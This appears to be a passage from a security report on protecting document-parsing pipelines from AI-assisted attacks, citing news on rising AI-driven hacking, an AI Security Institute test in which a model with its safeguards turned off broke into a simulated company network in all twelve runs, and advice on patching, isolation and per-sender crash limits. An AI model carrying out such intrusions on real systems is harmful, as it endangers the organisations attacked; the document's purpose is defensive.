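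*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's officials believe good security practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen. They found nothing new in the weaknesses the attackers exploited. The AI tools were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working without them, but they were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though later tools may not be.

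This is encouraging but only partly relevant to parsers. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes automated attempts on all of a target's internet-facing systems in quick succession. A single hostile contract sent by e-mail produces much less suspicious activity. An attack that needs thousands of uploads, like some of Hacktron's, would be easy to notice if the pipeline counted parser crashes for each sender and stopped accepting that sender's files after the first few.

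On 1 December the NCSC asked organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours rather than days, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The request followed a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all twelve runs, at a median cost of $168. A real attack would probably be harder, because the simulated network had no security staff to respond and the model's usual safeguards were off. The NCSC expects open models to reach similar ability during 2027.

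Patching within hours has its own risks. Johnson links recent outages in the United States partly to the rush to fix flaws that AI had found. An extractor update can also change a model's input without visibly failing, as a pandoc update did. Before switching, a team can run the old and new versions on a fixed set of its own documents and compare the results automatically.

A day's delay in patching matters less when the vulnerable parser is isolated, with no keys and no network access. If a fix isn't available yet, the team can stop accepting the affected format until it is.
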